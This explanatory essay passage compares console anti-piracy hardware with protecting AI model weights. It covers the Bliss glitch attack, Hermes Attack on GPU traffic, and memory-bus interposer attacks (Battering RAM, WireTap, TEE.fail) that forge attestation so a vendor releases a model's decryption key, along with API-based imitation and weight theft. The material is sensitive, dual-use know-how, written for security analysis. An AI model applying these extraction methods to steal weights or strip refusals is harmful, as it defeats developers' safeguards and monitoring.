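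The Xbox One's hardware held until 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the conference RE//verse. Microsoft could replace every layer of the system except the boot ROM, which is part of the silicon. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys also changed between versions, so breaking one did not help an attacker decrypt the next.

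Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that the boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of code. Gaasedelen's attack, Bliss, works without a bug in that code by briefly lowering the processor's supply voltage at chosen moments, which can make the processor skip or garble an instruction. The researchers who attacked AMD's built-in TPM used the same technique. In Bliss, the first voltage drop makes the security processor skip the code that turns on its memory protection. The second corrupts the copying of data from storage, so that the processor jumps to the attacker's instructions.

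Each drop works about once in 100 attempts, so both work in the same attempt about once in 10,000. At an assumed one second per attempt, the average wait would be just under three hours. Finding the right timing was far harder because Microsoft had added random delays and disabled the usual debugging connections. Gaasedelen had to restart the console up to millions of times while watching its power use for clues.

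Microsoft can't repair the flaw with an update, and Bliss gives its user control of everything that loads afterwards. TechSpot notes that this makes the console's keys and protected software available for study. But Bliss works only on the original model, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. Weston lists glitch protection among the features of the later Xbox One X. A commenter in crtasm's thread adds that Microsoft's servers could still recognise an original console and treat it as suspect.

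The design succeeded by Microsoft's own standard. It prevented piracy for more than 12 years, longer than the company sold the console. But its attackers were mostly hobbyists, and the machine's secrets were worth a few hundred dollars to each owner.

### A neural network rebuilt from the traffic to a graphics card

AI companies have sold models for use on customers' own hardware since well before today's chatbots. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes providers who license a private model to other companies for perhaps a million dollars a year, and considers a customer who wants to keep the model without paying the fee. The provider has protected the computer with Secure Boot, disk encryption and an isolated area of the processor, and nobody else can use the graphics card. But the weights still have to travel from the processor to the graphics card over an unencrypted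 PCIe connection.

The researchers placed a protocol analyser, a device engineers use to diagnose faults, between the computer and the card. An IOMMU can block a DMA card but not an analyser, because the analyser only records data the processor is already sending.

Interpreting the traffic was harder than recording it. Running a model on a single image produced between about 1 million and 4.3 million packets for the card, many of them out of order, and only 1% to 2% of all the captured packets were useful. The traffic also didn't include the type of each neural network layer, and NVIDIA does not publish the format of the commands sent to its cards.

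Zhu and colleagues therefore first ran models they already knew, and noted which small program the card received for each type of layer and where the important numbers appeared in the commands. They then ran the target model on one image, put the packets in order, discarded the irrelevant ones and looked up the rest in their notes. This gave them the order of the layers, their settings and the weights.

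In tests with three image-recognition models on three NVIDIA cards, the attack took 5 to 17 minutes to rebuild a model. The copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. For example, the original ResNet network and its copy both classified 91.45% of 10,000 test images correctly. Earlier attacks had recovered only part of a model or produced a less accurate one.

The main limit was the analyser's memory, which held 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction. A model of about 500 megabytes generated slightly more than that. The researchers mention a better analyser with 64 gigabytes of memory, but a language model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. They suggest recording a large model in sections and joining them afterwards, but did not test this.

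Their first proposed defence was to encrypt the connection, which ordinary graphics cards of the time could not do. NVIDIA has since added this encryption to its data-centre processors as part of confidential computing.

### How confidential computing releases the weights

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes secure enclaves as separating three roles: one company runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data. The company that runs the chip, usually a cloud provider, should not be able to see what the chip is computing. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

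Suppose an AI company lets a hospital run its model on the hospital's own server, but doesn't want the hospital to have the weights.

1. The hospital starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts everything that this machine writes to memory, so even the server's kernel can't read it.
2. The processor signs a report on the software in the virtual machine. The signing key has a certificate from the processor's maker.
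3. The graphics processor signs a report about itself in the same way.
4. The AI company's server checks both reports and then sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection.

An analyser on the PCIe connection would now record only encrypted traffic. But the weights are safe only if the reports can't be forged, because the AI company sends the key to any machine that passes the check in step 4.

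### Three attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The board gives the attacker access to the memory bus, the wires that carry data between the processor and its memory.

The cheapest was Battering RAM. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place, says that the interposer cost less than 50 euros and that the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so the server passes its checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects some memory requests. On the affected Intel servers, all SGX memory shares one encryption key, so the attacker can redirect a request from their own protected program to the victim's data, and the processor decrypts that data for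 them. In 2024, members of the same team had carried out a related attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD fixed it in software, but those fixes did not stop the interposer.

WireTap and TEE.fail both come from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and their interposers only record memory traffic. WireTap's was made from second-hand electronics and slowed older DDR4 memory enough to capture its traffic. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a server's attestation key, which signs its reports, within 45 minutes. TEE.fail extended the method to newer DDR5 memory and current processors.

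| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Second-hand electronics | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Access to protected data | Attestation key | Attestation keys, and secret keys from protected programs |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) stress the low price of their equipment because an earlier study had put the cost at about $170,000. They used tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated measuring instrument. The attacker also has to control the server's kernel, which is easy for the server's owner. Schneier quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

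### Reading a key without breaking the encryption

Chuang and colleagues exploited the fact that the encryption is deterministic, so they did not have to break it. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Someone watching the bus can therefore see when the data repeats, even though they can't read it.

That was enough to recover an attestation key. To sign a report, the processor uses a secret number, chosen afresh for each signature. It works through this number a few bits at a time, fetching the matching entry for each group of bits from a table it prepared earlier. Suppose it takes two bits at a time. The table has four entries, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their encrypted versions begin with, say, 7C, 1F, A9 and 40. If the attacker sees the processor fetch entries beginning with A9, 7C and 40, the secret number starts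 with 10 00 11.

The secret number reveals the signing key because the two are linked by an equation:

**s × k = h + r × d**

Here *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, *h* is the hash of the report, *k* is the secret number and *d* is the signing key. (The processor does this arithmetic with remainders, as on a clock.) Anyone who receives the report knows *r*, *s* and *h*. An attacker who also knows *k* can calculate *d* from a single signature.

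The server version of Intel's SGX uses weaker, deterministic encryption so that it can protect more memory. The earlier version for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, and it detected attempts to alter memory or restore old contents. But it could protect at most 512 megabytes, enough for about 256 million model weights of 2 bytes each. The server version protects up to a terabyte, enough for about 500 billion. Large AI models need that capacity, so they have to use the version with weaker encryption.

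### Forged reports for AI processors

Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing key from an Intel server that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. They could then use the key to sign any report for any computer, including one with no protection.

They tried this on software from Phala Network that runs programs in TDX virtual machines. They could also present a report from an NVIDIA graphics processor in a different computer as their own. The researchers ran two applications without protection, one of them an interface for a language model, and the server's checks still succeeded.

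The NVIDIA report was genuine, but it did not prove that the graphics processor was in the computer being checked. A cheater with a second TPM exploits the same gap. The AI company must rely on the protected software on the main processor to connect the two reports, and an attacker with Intel's attestation key can fake that software.

In the hospital example, an administrator with such a key could pass step 4 on an ordinary computer. The AI company's server would then send the decryption key, and the administrator could save the weights to disk. Chuang and colleagues did not steal a commercial model this way, but nothing in the procedure would prevent it. The administrator wouldn't have to attack the hospital's own server, because the key could come from any Intel server that the AI company accepts.

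Better attestation would not be a complete solution either. Chuang and colleagues also took a secret key directly from a program protected by SGX, without needing the attestation key. They used it to obtain the master key of Secret, a blockchain network designed to keep its users' data private. On AMD's latest server processors, they recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the server's operator, but it only stops software from seeing the encrypted data and doesn't stop a device on the bus.

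### The makers' answer

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the researchers expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

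The companies' position is consistent, because they designed these products for data centres, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the motherboards. A cloud provider with thousands of customers would also have a lot to lose if it attacked one of them. But some customers bought the technology because they were promised they would not have to trust the operator, and several blockchain networks accepted any computer that could produce a valid report, wherever it was.

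By 2026, some of these networks were adding checks on a processor's location. According to Chuang and colleagues, one approach verifies that the processor is in a known cloud data centre. A stricter one accepts only processors on a list of individual chips known to be in secure places, much as an employer keeps a list of its laptops' TPM keys.

These checks help an AI company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, but they don't help with the hospital. The company would know exactly which processor it was dealing with and that the hospital had it, but it would still have to trust the hospital, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

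The Xbox One shows that a company can do better by designing against physical attacks from the start. But Chen's team had one product with one processor, and Microsoft controlled everything that ran on it. A server has to accept standard memory modules that its owner can replace.

### Why a tolerable failure rate for a game is a disaster for a model

A model's weights are easier to protect than an opponent's position in one respect, because a customer can get answers from a model without ever seeing its weights, while a game client needs the position of an opponent who is about to appear. In most other respects, the AI company is worse off than the game developer.

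A cheater has to keep obtaining opponents' positions throughout every match, because each one loses its value within seconds, and has to reconnect each time to a server that can refuse entry. A thief has to copy an AI model's weights only once, and they stay valuable for months or years, until better models are widely available.

Stolen weights also run on any suitable hardware without connecting to a server, so the company may never learn of the theft. Copied Xbox games were less useful because an unmodified Xbox would not run them.

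The largest difference is how much failure each company can accept. Suppose that 10,000 customers hold a protected copy of a model, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of extracting the weights. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99.995%, and on average ten do. Ten cheaters among 10,000 players would be an excellent result for a game company, but a single extraction could put the AI company's model on the internet.

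| Number of holders | Chance of at least one extraction if each has a 0.1% chance | If each has a 0.001% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

Giving the model to one-hundredth as many customers reduces the risk about as much as making the hardware 100 times harder to break, and is usually much easier. To keep the chance that any of 10,000 holders breaks the hardware below 1%, each holder's chance would have to be no more than about one in a million.

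The holders' chances of breaking the hardware are correlated because they all have the same kind. If the only danger were a 0.1% chance that somebody discovers a design flaw, the overall risk would be 0.1% however many customers had a copy. But a single flaw makes every copy vulnerable at once, and its discoverer can share it. The average customer's skill matters little, because someone who can break the hardware needs only one machine, and wide distribution makes one easy to get.

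Microsoft's $600 target is also a poor guide for protecting AI models. It was enough to make piracy a bad deal for one household. By the same reasoning, an attack on a model that costs a million dollars a year to license would have to cost more than a million dollars. TEE.fail costs under $1,000, and even the old estimate of $170,000 is far below that threshold.

### Is the protection still worth having?

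The best-known report on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research institute RAND. It lists 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights and defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access to them, and using confidential computing to protect the weights while a model is running.

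RAND's report supports protective hardware as one layer of security inside a building that the developer or a trusted partner controls. An attacker there has to get past guards, cameras and colleagues before attaching anything to a motherboard. Giving protected copies of the weights to thousands of customers removes those other layers and conflicts with the report's advice to keep few copies. For the highest security level, the report proposes developing hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers, much as banks use sealed modules for their cryptographic keys.

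Others want to seal the hardware more thoroughly so that it can be trusted outside such buildings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting an AI processor and a second processor that monitors it in the same tamper-resistant enclosure. The main aim is to enforce rules on how people use powerful chips, but an enclosure that also contained the memory would leave no slot for an interposer like those used in the 2025 attacks. An owner could still take as long as they liked to open the enclosure, and could practise on other units first. The Xbox One resisted such owners for 12 years, but a state trying to obtain a leading AI model would have far more money and better laboratories than they did.

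Imperfect protection is easier to justify for ordinary commercial models. A hospital is an identifiable customer with a contract and a reputation, and it would probably pay for a licence rather than have its staff solder an interposer. Encrypted weights stop a curious employee from copying a file, and they make it hard for anyone who extracts the model to claim it was an accident. The protection also has to last only until the model is out of date, so if a leak would cost the company some licence fees, a two-year delay might be enough.

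That reasoning fails if the danger lies in what the model can do. A model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one appears. Its developer can train it to refuse such requests and can monitor its own servers for misuse, but a thief with the weights can train the refusals away and run the model unmonitored. The protection would have to work on every copy for as long as the danger lasts. No published evidence suggests that hardware in an attacker's possession can do that.

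### Keeping the model on a server

Alternatively, the AI company can keep the weights on its own server. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, as a player in cloud gaming receives only a picture, and has no hardware to attach an interposer or analyser to. A game server that enforces fog of war similarly keeps part of the game's data off the player's machine.

This arrangement has drawbacks. The hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records to another company, and a car can't wait for a distant server before braking. Confidential computing can help with the first problem by protecting the hospital's data from the AI company's staff and cloud provider. Here the server's operator has physical access to the hardware, so the hospital has to decide whether to trust the security of the operator's building.

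A customer can also collect many of a model's answers and use them, with the questions, to train another model to imitate it. Zhu and colleagues list several early examples. In 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford University trained a small model from Meta on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like OpenAI's model in simple conversations and cost less than $600 to make.

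An imitation is usually worse than a stolen copy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) found that imitation models picked up the original's style but gained little ability on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Covering more tasks takes more questions, which pass through the company's server, so the company can charge for them, limit their number and close accounts that seem to be collecting training data. But a patient imitator can spread the questions over many accounts and make them look like ordinary use, which is the same difficulty a game company faces when it judges players by their aim.

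Some of a model's actual weights can also leak through its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using the detailed probabilities returned with the answers. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder, which they could do for every customer at once because the models were still on their own servers.
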